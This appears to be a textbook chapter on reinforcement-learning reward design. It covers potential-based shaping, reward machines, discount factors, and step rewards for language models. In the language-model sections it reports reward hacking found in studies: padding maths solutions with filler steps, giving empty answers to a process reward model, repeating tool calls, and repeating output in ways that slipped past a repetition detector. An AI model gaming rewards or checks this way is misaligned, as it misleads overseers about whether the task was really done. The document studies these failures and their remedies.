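Potential-based shaping aims to speed up learning, and how well it does so depends on the potential. Parr's example is a version of Cart Pole in which the only ordinary reward is a penalty for letting the pole fall. Until the agent's estimates reflect that penalty, they are the same for an upright pole and a badly leaning one. If the potential is minus the pole's angle from vertical in radians, shaping adds a penalty of about 0.05 as soon as the lean grows from 0.10 to 0.15, long before the pole falls.

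The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. The shaped value of the best action is then 0 in every state, and the shaped value of any worse action is negative, so an agent that looked only at the next expected reward would choose correctly. In Sowerby and colleagues' terms, the subjective discount is zero. A designer who knew the optimal values would have little need for learning, but a rough estimate of them can still help.

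Ng and colleagues tested such estimates on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a penalty of 1 per step. Each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal therefore makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, so the researchers estimated the value of a state as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, or −20 at 16 squares away. Agents learned faster with either this estimate or half of it as the potential than with no shaping, which suggests that the potential doesn't have to be very accurate.

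Shaping is closely related to the starting estimates discussed in the previous section. Parr credits Eric Wiewiora with observing that adding a potential has the same effect on learning as starting the agent's value estimates at that potential. For example, at γ = 0.95, a potential of 20 in every state except the goal turns the goal reward of 20 from that section into the step penalty it was compared with. This potential helps exploration just as optimistic starting estimates do.

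A poor potential can slow learning for the same reason. Suppose a designer uses straight-line distance to the goal in a maze, and a dead end lies right beside the goal. The agent then behaves as if it had started with a high estimate for the dead end, and it has to unlearn this. If the estimate is 50 too high and each visit corrects a tenth of the remaining error, the error takes 38 visits to fall below 1. The tier potentials in the Flag Grid experiment caused a similar delay by rewarding the agent for staying put. Parr points out that the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same, but the training budget may run out before the agent learns that policy.

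### Loops in the original reward

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves whichever policy is best under the original reward, even if the designer doesn't want that policy. If the designer in the running example keeps the reward of 1 for the easy subtask and adds potential-based shaping, looping is still worth 24.6 and finishing 14.9. Shaping shifts both values by the same amount, so no choice of potential will change the gap between them.

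The designer therefore has to decide which rewards define the task and which only guide the agent, and move the guidance into the potential function. Krakovna and colleagues classify the rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners as shaping. Fixing the design would have required replacing those rewards and adding one for finishing the race, because the agent's only reward was the game score.

Moving a subtask into the potential has a drawback if the designer wants the subtask done for its own sake. The targets now give no net reward over a full loop, so an optimal agent will knock them down only if this helps with something else. Shaping may also draw the agent to a distraction early in training, when it has received the 0.99 at step 4 but has not yet learned about the loss at step 6.

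### Potentials at the end of an episode

In an episode that ends after N steps, the leftover term γ^N·Φ(s_N) does not vanish, and it can change the best policy if the agent can influence where or when the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states, each one step away from a current state with a potential of 0. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

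Grześ had earlier suggested setting the extra reward on the last step to zero. This fails because the sum of extra rewards then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which can also differ between routes. He instead sets the potential of the final state to zero and applies the formula as usual. The last extra reward is then −Φ of the second-to-last state, which takes back whatever the agent has gained from rising potentials. In his example, the two final states are again worth 0 and 100.

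If every episode ends in the same state and there is no discounting, the leftover is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. In Klassen's row, the goal has a potential of 9, so every route from the first position to the goal gains 9. Long episodes with discounting are also fairly safe. At γ = 0.99, a final potential of 1,000 adds 366 to the return after 100 steps but only 0.04 after 1,000.

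Grześ sets a state's potential to zero only in episodes that stop there, so the state keeps its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. He includes episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps, which is correct when the agent counts no rewards after the stop. When a time limit is a truncation and the agent bootstraps from the next state, the designer should keep that state's ordinary potential. The agent's estimate for the state is already lower by Φ(s_N), and the last extra reward has to make up for this.

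Grześ extends the argument to teams of agents, where the aim is to preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In one of his examples, two agents make two moves and end with 10, 9 or −10. If the designer leaves a potential of 25 on the worst outcome, its value without discounting rises from −10 to 15, and ending there becomes a new equilibrium.

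### Rewarding each subtask once

The other approach is to give the subtask reward only the first time the agent completes the subtask in an episode. In the running example, looping forever then earns only 0.97. The best policy is to do the easy subtask once and then start the hard task, which the agent finishes at step 34. The return is 0.97 + 14.35 = 15.3, slightly more than the 14.9 for starting the hard task immediately.

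A once-only reward, unlike a potential-based one, can change the best policy. Here it makes the agent spend four steps on the easy subtask, which is what the designer wants if the subtask has value of its own. If the reward were below about 0.61, the agent would skip the subtask. However long the episode lasts, the subtask rewards can add no more than their sum to the return, but that sum can be large. With thirty different easy subtasks, each worth 1 and taking 4 steps, an agent that does them all before the hard task has a return of about 21.7 and finishes the hard task at step 150 instead of step 30.

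A once-only reward also changes what the agent needs to observe. If the agent sees only its position, it can't tell whether it has already collected the reward, yet knocking the targets down is worth 1 the first time and nothing later. A deterministic policy without memory has to choose the same action beside the targets both times, so it either keeps returning to them or never knocks them down. The reward has broken the Markov property, and the designer restores it by adding a record of past rewards to the state.

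Ng and colleagues did this in a task like Flag Grid, with four flags and a goal. They enlarged the state to include the flags already collected, and used this record in the potential:

Φ(s) = −t·(5 − n − 0.5)/5

Here n is the number of subgoals reached and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 50, the potential is −45 at the start and rises by 10 with each flag. Since the agent cannot lose a flag, it receives each 10 only once. The potential is 0 at the goal, so the last step adds 5 and every successful route gains a total of 45.

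The size of the record depends on whether the subtasks have a fixed order. If they do, the record only has to store how many of the m subtasks are complete, which gives m + 1 possibilities. If the agent can do them in any order, the record has to store which ones are complete, which gives 2^m. With three subtasks, there are 4 possibilities in a fixed order and 8 in any order. With 22, there are 23 and about 4.2 million.

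### Reward machines

A reward machine records an agent's progress in a standard form. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. The machine has a small number of states and moves between them when certain events happen in the environment, and each move has a reward. For example, a robot might have to pick up a parcel, scan it and deliver it.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
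|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | Robot picks up the parcel | Picked up | 1 |
| Picked up | Robot scans the parcel | Scanned | 1 |
| Scanned | Robot delivers the parcel | Finished | 20 |

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged and gives no reward. If the robot drops the parcel and picks it up again, it earns nothing for the second pickup because the machine is already in the "picked up" state, and scanning the parcel ten times earns a total of 1. The agent chooses its actions based on both the environment state and the machine state, so its choice can depend on which subtask comes next.

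The designer can also replace the two rewards of 1 with potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 0 on the machine's states. At γ = 0.99, the robot then receives 0.99 for the pickup, 0.98 for the scan and 20 − 2 = 18 for the delivery. Each step of waiting gives a reward of −0.01 after the pickup and −0.02 after the scan. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is zero, so they guide the robot early on, but only the delivery reward contributes to its total return.

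A learning algorithm can also reuse experience because the designer has written out the machine's rules. When the robot walks down a corridor before picking up the parcel, the algorithm can calculate what the machine would have done if the robot had already scanned the parcel. One step in the environment can therefore train the agent for all three unfinished stages.

The machine gives the right rewards only if the detector reports events correctly. If the detector reports a delivery whenever the parcel is near the door, the robot will earn 20 for leaving it there. The agent must also be unable to alter the record. If the designer adds a move from "picked up" back to "nothing done" when the robot drops the parcel, but attaches no penalty to it, the bicycle problem returns, because the robot can earn 1 each time it drops the parcel and picks it up again.

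Crafter, a benchmark that Danijar Hafner published in 2021, uses once-only rewards on a larger scale. It is a two-dimensional, Minecraft-style survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, drinking water and making an iron pickaxe. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It needs wood for a table, a pickaxe and a sword, but only the first piece it collects earns a reward. The agent must learn the value of later pieces from what it can make with them.

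Crafter also gives 0.1 for each point of health the agent regains and subtracts 0.1 for each point it loses. This is undiscounted potential-based shaping, with a tenth of the agent's health as the potential. Without discounting, getting hurt and recovering adds nothing, however often it happens. An agent that starts with the full 9 points and dies loses 0.9 overall, while one that survives to the time limit in full health loses nothing. The final potential therefore acts as a small penalty for dying, which suits a survival game.

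The agent can see only part of its record of achievements. The image it receives shows its surroundings and inventory, so it can see that it has made a pickaxe, but not whether it has already eaten a cow or defeated a zombie. An agent without memory therefore cannot always tell which achievements still carry a reward.

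## Rewarding the intermediate steps of language models

When a language model solves a maths problem, it usually writes its reasoning as a series of steps, and a designer can reward each step as well as the final answer. A reward machine would need a detector for every useful event, but no simple program can tell whether a sentence of reasoning has moved the solution forward. Designers therefore often train a second language model, called a process reward model, to score the steps.

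### Why adding up scores favours longer solutions

A process reward model reads the question and the solution so far and estimates whether the steps are correct, usually as a number between 0 and 1. To label training data for such a model, Gao, Xu and colleagues (*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, 2024) had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any completion reached the right answer. A pointless step can pass this test because it doesn't stop later steps from reaching the right answer.

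During reinforcement learning, the model received the score of each step as a reward, plus 5 for a correct final answer. No score is below zero, so every additional step raises the return. If a filler step scores 0.15, 34 of them add 5.1, more than the reward for a correct answer. Filler is in effect a reward loop, because each filler step earns reward without advancing the solution.

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested it on MATH, a benchmark of difficult maths problems. As training went on, the solutions grew longer and filled up with short, meaningless steps, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. In one sample, asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the model began with a vague outline whose steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, then continued with filler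 that scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The return was 146.42. Even if 5 of that came from a correct answer, the solution must have had at least 142 steps, because no step can score more than 1.

Before training, the model solved 24.9 percent of the MATH problems. Training on the reward for correct answers alone raised this to 30.6 percent. When step scores were added to this reward, accuracy fell to 11.2 percent after the first pass through the training data and kept falling. The combined reward has the wrong optimum, because a model that pads its solutions gets a higher return than one that solves the problem and stops.

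Gao and colleagues tested two familiar remedies on artificially padded solutions, and neither fully solved the problem. One subtracts a constant penalty per step, but padding could still increase the total reward. The other divides the total by the number of steps, but a model can raise this average by repeating its highest-scoring step. For example, steps that score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95 have an average of 0.75, and nine more copies of the last step raise it to 0.90.

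### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two other changes to the step rewards. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

reward for step k = min(score_k − η, 0)

A good step then earns nothing and a bad step loses something, so padding can't raise the return. Delta pays the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. In a solution with K steps, the rewards are

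- score_k − score_(k+1) for every step before step K−1
- score_(K−1) for step K−1
- 0 for step K, because the reward for a correct answer already covers it.

The table shows both applied to the eight scores that Gao and colleagues report for their sample, with an illustrative threshold of 0.9.

| Step | Score | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.02 |
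| 4 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 6 (filler) | 0.20 | −0.70 | 0.08 |
| 7 (filler) | 0.12 | −0.78 | 0.12 |
| 8 (filler) | 0.13 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Total | 5.23 | −2.25 | 0.98 |

If the model had stopped after step 5, the totals would have been 4.78 for the raw scores, 0 for Clip and 0.98 for Delta. The filler therefore raises the total by 0.45 under the raw scores, lowers it by 2.25 under Clip and doesn't change it under Delta. Clip still doesn't penalize repeating a step that scores above 0.9, and leaving out a necessary but difficult step that scores 0.7 raises the total by 0.2.

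Step 5's reward of 0.73 is large only because step 6 is bad, but the algorithm evaluates each step by the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. Under Delta, this sum equals the step's own score, which is 0.93 for step 5 and 0.20 for step 6. A filler step therefore gets a lower sum than a useful one, and the model can't make up the difference by writing more.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but differs in sign and timing. With the score as the potential and no discounting, shaping would give step k a reward of score_k − score_(k−1), the current score minus the previous one. Delta gives the current score minus the next one. If the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards from step k onwards telescope to −score_(k−1), which is fixed before the model writes step k and so cannot affect which step is best. The Delta rewards telescope to score_k, which the model can influence.

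Unlike shaping, Delta can therefore change which policy is best. Over a whole solution, the remainder is the score of the first step. Suppose one opening step scores 0.98 and leads to a correct answer 70 percent of the time, while another scores 0.80 and succeeds 73 percent of the time. With a reward of 5 for a correct answer, their returns are 0.98 + 3.50 = 4.48 and 0.80 + 3.65 = 4.45, so Delta gives the higher return to the opening that succeeds less often. The distortion is limited because the remainder is at most 1, well below the reward for a correct answer.

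On the 1.5B model, accuracy was 30.3 percent with Clip, 30.7 percent with Delta and 31.4 percent with Clip followed by Delta. Gao and colleagues tested the combination on five more models. The percentages below are for MATH, with each model always choosing its most likely next word.

| Model | Before training | Correct answers only | With Clip and Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.90 | 30.58 | 31.44 |
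| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 69.98 | 70.26 | 70.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.00 | 76.34 | 76.78 |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.54 | 60.14 | 60.54 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 75.30 | 76.42 | 76.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.30 | 83.16 | 83.38 |

The step rewards raised five models' scores by less than one point and lowered the sixth's by 0.4 points. When words were sampled at random from the models' output probabilities, the step rewards raised all six scores, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Clip and Delta clearly prevent the collapse to 11 percent, but the evidence that step rewards improve on a reward for correct answers is much weaker.

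### Rewarding a change in progress

*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin et al., 2026) applies the idea of rewarding differences to agents that work through a series of images. In one task, the agent reads the text in each image and must later say which image contained a particular word. Earlier images disappear from view, so the agent must also store what it has read.

The researchers divide each task into subgoals and arrange them in a graph of their dependencies. A program checks the agent's evidence for each subgoal against annotations, so no learned model scores the steps. A subgoal counts as verified only if everything it depends on is verified too. Progress is essentially the share of subgoals verified, and the reward for an action is the change in progress, minus a penalty if the action was an error. With ten subgoals, verifying one gives 0.1, losing its evidence gives −0.1, and an error subtracts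 0.1.

Apart from the error penalty, this is potential-based shaping without discounting, except that Chen and colleagues do not set the final potential to zero, because they want the agent to maximise final progress. Progress reaches 1 only when the agent has verified every subgoal, including the answer.

They also prove that only differences of this kind earn exactly nothing over every closed loop. Let F(x, y) be the reward for moving from progress x to progress y. The theorem states that F sums to zero over every closed loop if and only if

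F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x)

for some single function h. One direction is the telescoping sum from the previous section. For the other, define h(x) as F(0, x). Going from 0 to x and back must earn nothing, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 must also earn nothing, so h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0, which rearranges to the formula.

Designers can choose h. Chen and colleagues use h(x) = x. With h(x) = x², progress near the end would be rewarded more than progress at the start. The theorem does not imply that every reward that breaks the formula rewards loops. For example, a constant penalty per step breaks it but penalizes every loop. The sums ignore discounting.

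The natural alternative is a cumulative reward, which after every action equals the agent's current level of progress. Suppose a task has ten subgoals and allows 20 actions. An agent that verifies nine subgoals with its first action and then waits without answering earns a total of 20 × 0.9 = 18. An agent that advances steadily and finishes with its last action earns 10.5. If the reward is instead the change in progress, the first agent earns 0.9 and the second earns 1.

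Chen and colleagues compared the two rewards on a model with 3 billion parameters, keeping the training budget and the update rule the same. The agent completed 25.8 percent of 500 test episodes with the reward for changes and 22.6 percent with the cumulative reward. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 3.2-point difference runs from 1.0 to 5.6 points. On a separate set of 200 episodes, the figures were 15.5 and 12.0 percent. With no progress reward, the agent completed 23.8 percent of the 500 episodes, so the cumulative reward seems to have reduced performance.

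The full ViStep-RL system shows a larger gain, but it changes more than this one choice. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it completed 60.0 percent of 200 episodes, compared with 48.5 percent for a standard method that rewards only the final answer. ViStep-RL also updates the model on a few selected actions rather than on the whole attempt. When both versions did this, replacing the final-answer reward with the progress reward raised completion from 53.5 to 60.0 percent. This still compares a progress reward with a final-answer reward, so only the 3.2-point difference measures the benefit of rewarding changes rather than levels.

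### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

One wrong step is often enough to ruin a proof, however good the other steps are. Summing the rewards for each step lets the good steps make up for the wrong one. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a structural bias in how standard reinforcement learning assigns credit.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) present PURE, a method that values a whole solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that lowest score as its return, and later steps receive zero. For example, if four steps score 0.8, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6, on a scale where wrong steps score below zero, the first three each receive a return of −0.5 and the fourth receives zero.

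| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the return is the sum of the scores, even the wrong step has a positive return, and ten more steps at 0.8 would add 8 to it, whereas they would add nothing if the return is the minimum. Cheng and colleagues implement the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others, then adding up the results as usual, so the rest of the training code stays unchanged.

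In one of their training examples, the sum raised the probability of the opening steps, in which the model thought about the problem, and lowered the probability of the incorrect solution steps. A model trained on enough such examples ends up discussing problems without solving them. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, a 7-billion-parameter maths model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as training on correct answers in about 30 percent of the steps.

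The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around training step 270, the model began to give empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." The process reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. A minimum over very few steps is also easy to keep high, since there are fewer chances to make a mistake.

Adding a reward for correct answers on 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable. The combined reward averaged 53.3, compared with 48.3 for rewarding correct answers alone, but 4.5 of those 5 points come from a single benchmark, AMC23. On a general-purpose model of the same size, the combined reward led by 3.8 points, and the gain was spread more evenly.

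The choice of baseline can also affect the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues tried using the average step reward of other answers to the same question as a baseline, subtracting it from each step's reward. When that average is positive, an answer with more steps has more subtracted in total, and the model learned to put its entire solution into one very long step.

### Repeated tool calls

Many language-model agents solve tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, over several turns. Rewarding these calls can also lead agents to repeat them. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) encourages tool use by giving the agent 0.1 for every turn with a valid tool call, up to a maximum of 1. The agent also receives 1 if it succeeds at the task and −1 if it fails. With the cap, an agent that fails after ten calls totals 0, less than the 1 it would get for succeeding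 without any calls. Without the cap, thirty useless calls and a failure would total 2. The cap doesn't prevent all unnecessary calls, since an agent that needs three can still gain 0.7 by making seven more.

Agents can repeat tool calls even when the extra calls earn no reward. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained an agent to answer chemistry questions that require 3.15 tool calls on average. One version of the reward was recall, the share of the required calls that the agent made, with no penalty for other calls. With this reward, the agent made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats, and in 97 percent of episodes it used up its budget without giving an answer.

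Dariani and colleagues fixed this by also rewarding precision, the share of the agent's calls that were required. They used the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. An agent that makes 18 calls to cover 3 required ones has a recall of 1, a precision of 1/6 and an F1 score of about 0.29. With F1 rewards, the agent made about the right number of calls and always stopped. They gave this reward once per attempt, so the failure does not depend on rewarding each turn.

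When a language model judges an agent's turns, the agent can earn reward by only appearing to make an effort. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), an agent can earn a reward meant for repeatedly fixing and retrying code by running the same test command several times. The paper adds a second, rule-based reward of −1 for patterns such as consecutive repetition and 0 otherwise. Because this reward is never positive, the agent can't gain by exploiting it. In *VAGEN* (2025), agents repeated sentences that had earned high rewards before, even when they no longer fitted the situation. *VAGEN* subtracts 0.1 from the reward when a response is both repetitive and wrong, so the agent can still repeat a description that remains true.

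### Rewarding only the outcome

A designer can avoid all these problems by rewarding only the final result. *MUA-RL* (2025) does this for agents that talk to a user while using tools, with a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The agent earns nothing for the form or number of its calls, and it can find a route the designer did not foresee. Designers can also misjudge which steps help. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) found that naively designed rewards for each turn lowered performance on customer service tasks by up to 14 percentage points.

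An outcome reward is still only as reliable as the checker that judges the outcome. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in their mixture, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the answer checker marked correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from answers that a repetition detector flagged helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

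The main objection to outcome rewards is that they are sparse on long tasks. Suppose an agent has a 70 percent chance of getting each step right and must get all of them right. With ten steps, it succeeds in 2.8 percent of attempts, and a batch of eight attempts has about a 20 percent chance of containing a success. With twenty steps, the chance of a success in the batch falls to about 0.6 percent. If all eight attempts fail, methods that compare attempts have nothing to learn from. *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that outcome rewards also give full credit to correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. It uses a weighted average of a process score and the outcome reward, and reports that 2,500 training examples were then enough to match results for which other methods needed 50,100.

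*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of reward timing from that of reward content. The agent searches Wikipedia in its first turn and answers a question in its second. It gave exactly the right answer 50.1 percent of the time when it was rewarded after each turn, and 33.5 percent of the time when the same rewards were added up and given at the end. Both versions have the same best policy, so the difference comes from how well the agent can tell which turn led to the reward.

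With only the outcome reward, the agent's accuracy was 0, compared with 15.6 percent for an untrained version of the model. Training had evidently broken down, so this is weak evidence about outcome rewards in general. The per-turn method also takes a lot of computation on long tasks, where it is most useful, because it samples several continuations at every turn. With eight continuations and five turns, it needs 4,096 attempts per question. Wei and colleagues avoided this branching by using PPO, and per-turn rewards again did best on search and game tasks.

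The case for step rewards is therefore stronger when the agent rarely succeeds. Gao and colleagues gained little from them on maths problems that their models often solved already, while Chen and colleagues gained 6.5 points on tasks with many dependent subgoals. Modecrua and colleagues recommend that designers first check in recorded attempts how well each step reward distinguishes successes from failures. For instance, rewarding an agent for looking up a customer's account is of little use if it does so in every attempt, and harmful if it does so more often when it fails.

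## Choosing the discount factor and the horizon

At γ = 0.99, the agent in the running example does better by looping than by finishing. Changing only the discount factor can reverse this. The table varies γ and keeps the easy reward of 1 every 4 steps and the hard reward of 20 at step 30. The last column shows how large the hard reward would have to be for finishing to be the better policy.

| γ | Effective horizon | Return from looping | Return from finishing | Hard-task reward needed |
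|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 560 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 2.12 | 0.94 | 45.0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4.62 | 4.52 | 20.5 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 7.96 | 8.27 | 19.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 24.6 | 14.9 | 33.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 249.6 | 19.4 | 257 |

A reward of 20 is enough only if γ lies between about 0.953 and 0.975, or horizons of 21 to 40 steps. Below this range, the hard task's reward has little effect on the agent's behavior. At γ = 0.90, a reward at step 30 keeps less than 5 percent of its value, while the first easy reward, at step 4, keeps 73 percent.

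When γ is above the band, the problem comes from loops after the point where the hard task would have ended. At γ = 0.99, the seven easy rewards that fit into the first 30 steps are worth 6.0 in total, compared with 14.9 for finishing the task. Later loops add another 18.6, which the agent gives up if it ends the episode.

The reward needed is lowest at γ ≈ 0.965, where it is 19.0, so a reward of 18 would lose to the loop at every discount factor. The band would also disappear if the hard task took 32 steps instead of 30, because a reward of 20 would then lose at every discount factor.

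As γ approaches 1, the return from looping grows without limit, roughly as 0.25/(1−γ), but the return from finishing can never exceed the finishing reward. So if nothing follows the finish, no finite one-off reward can make finishing better than looping forever at every γ below 1. For example, a finishing reward of a million gives a lower return than looping once γ is above about 0.99999975.

Tuning γ is therefore a poor way to repair this design. If the designer removes the loop's net reward with potential-based shaping, finishing is the better policy at every γ above 0. The designer can then choose γ for other reasons, such as how easily the agent learns.

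### Average reward

The average reward of a policy is its total reward over N steps divided by N, as N grows without limit. Looping has an average reward of 0.25. Finishing has an average reward of 0, because 20/N approaches 0, as would any finite total divided by N. Average reward therefore ranks looping above finishing, as a discount factor very close to 1 does, unless finishing restarts the task, which the next section covers.

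*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) uses a small unending task to show how discounting can go wrong. In one state, the agent can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a reward of 2 on the fifth step. If both routes take five steps to return to that state, going right has the higher average reward per step, 0.4 against 0.2. A discounting agent prefers going right only if 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, which requires γ above about 0.84. With a lower γ, it takes the smaller reward every round and earns half as much.

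Average reward also has a weakness, because it ignores temporary differences in reward. An agent that stands idle for a million steps and then starts to loop still has an average reward of 0.25. Blackwell optimality is a stricter standard that requires a policy to be optimal at every γ from some critical value up to 1. In the running example, the critical value is about 0.975, and the Blackwell-optimal policy is to start looping at once.

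### Discounting as part of the goal

Researchers disagree about whether a designer may choose γ freely. If γ expresses what the designer wants, changing it from 0.99 to 0.97 changes the agent's task. If it is only a setting of the learning algorithm, the designer should choose the value that produces the best behaviour by some other measure.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives discounting from preferences. The argument starts from seven axioms about how a rational agent ranks ways of behaving over time. One of them, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank its later plans the same way before and after it takes an action. From the axioms it follows that the utility of taking action a in state s has the form

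U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a)·E[U(s′)]

This resembles the Bellman equation, except that the discount Γ can vary with the state and action. Γ can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the weight on distant rewards eventually shrinks toward zero.

Pitis argues that a fixed γ is too restrictive, using an example in which an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. Pitis assigns a utility of 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to staying on the middle path and 50 to staying on the high path, and also assigns utilities to four routes on which the agent jumps down. At γ = 0.9, the utilities of the low path and these four routes determine all the rewards. Those rewards imply a utility of −30 for staying on the high path and −20 for staying on the middle path, which reverses the intended order. Every other fixed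 γ below 1 also reverses it.

The best policy, however, survives the choice of γ. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1 there is exactly one reward function that preserves the optimal utilities U*, and the best policy with them:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ·E[U*(s′)]

Suppose the designer of the running example judges behaviour at γ = 0.97, where finishing is best, but wants to train the agent at γ = 0.90. The formula gives a reward of 0.60 for the first step of the hard task, rising to 1.40 for the 29th, and 20 for the last. The intermediate rewards make up for the agent's shorter horizon. But the designer needs to know the optimal utilities to calculate the new rewards, and they may rank suboptimal policies wrongly, which matters because many agents never reach the optimum in practice.

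In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to the four standard axioms of expected utility. It requires that adding the same step t to the front of two histories, A and B, make the preference for A over B γ(t) times as strong. They prove that preferences obey all five axioms if and only if some reward function, which depends only on the latest step, and some discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 reproduce them.

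The designer's preferences thus determine the kind of objective. If γ(t) is always 1, the objective is total or average reward, and if γ(t) is a constant below 1, the objective is ordinary discounted reward. If γ(t) keeps returning to 0, the task can be episodic. To test whether γ should be 1, a designer can imagine a coin toss between a very good history and a poor one, with one dull step added before one of them. Setting γ = 1 is right only if the designer does not care which history the extra step delays.

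In the running example, a designer who passes this test and means the rewards of 1 and 20 literally should want the agent to loop, because without discounting the loop's total exceeds 20 from step 84 onward. If the designer doesn't want the agent to loop, the rewards are wrong, and lowering γ only hides the mistake.

Few designers choose γ by examining their preferences, which weakens this view. Its value also depends on how long a step lasts. If the agent acts twice as often, the designer has to raise γ from 0.97 to about 0.985 to express the same preference.

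### A shorter horizon as protection against error

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, treat γ as a tuning parameter. They separate the evaluation discount, which is part of the task and is used to score the finished policy, from the planning discount, which the agent uses to compute that policy. If the agent knows exactly how its actions change the state, planning with a lower discount can save computation but cannot improve the policy. If it has to estimate those effects from limited data, a lower planning discount can lead to a better policy, even when the evaluation discount is high.

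The reason is overfitting. At γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, so if it knows the rewards, errors about what happens next don't affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on how actions change the state. With 10 states and 2 actions, the paper's theorem gives 1 such policy for γ = 0 and at least 256, out of 1,024 possible policies, for γ close enough to 1. An agent choosing among more policies is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of chance features of the data.

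Jiang and colleagues express the trade-off as a limit on how much return the agent can lose. Writing H for the planning horizon 1/(1−γ) and H_eval for the evaluation horizon, the loss is, with probability at least 1−δ, no more than

(H_eval − H)·R_max + 2H²·R_max·√(log(2·S·A·P/δ)/(2n))

Here R_max is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of policies that could be optimal, and n is the number of samples for each action in each state. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and the second is the loss from errors in the estimated model, which shrinks as the agent collects more data. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the first term from 0 to 90 R_max but cuts H² from 10,000 to 100.

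The experiments used 1,000 randomly generated tasks and an evaluation discount of 0.99. With 5 to 50 short recordings of random behaviour as data, the best planning discount was on average well below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. Cross-validation, which plans on one part of the data and scores the result on the rest, came close to the best fixed value at every data size.

The method is useful only if the number of possibly optimal policies grows gradually with γ, because otherwise a small change in γ could have a drastic effect. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the growth appears to be gradual. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) found that a shorter horizon might be especially helpful when the agent can't observe the whole state.

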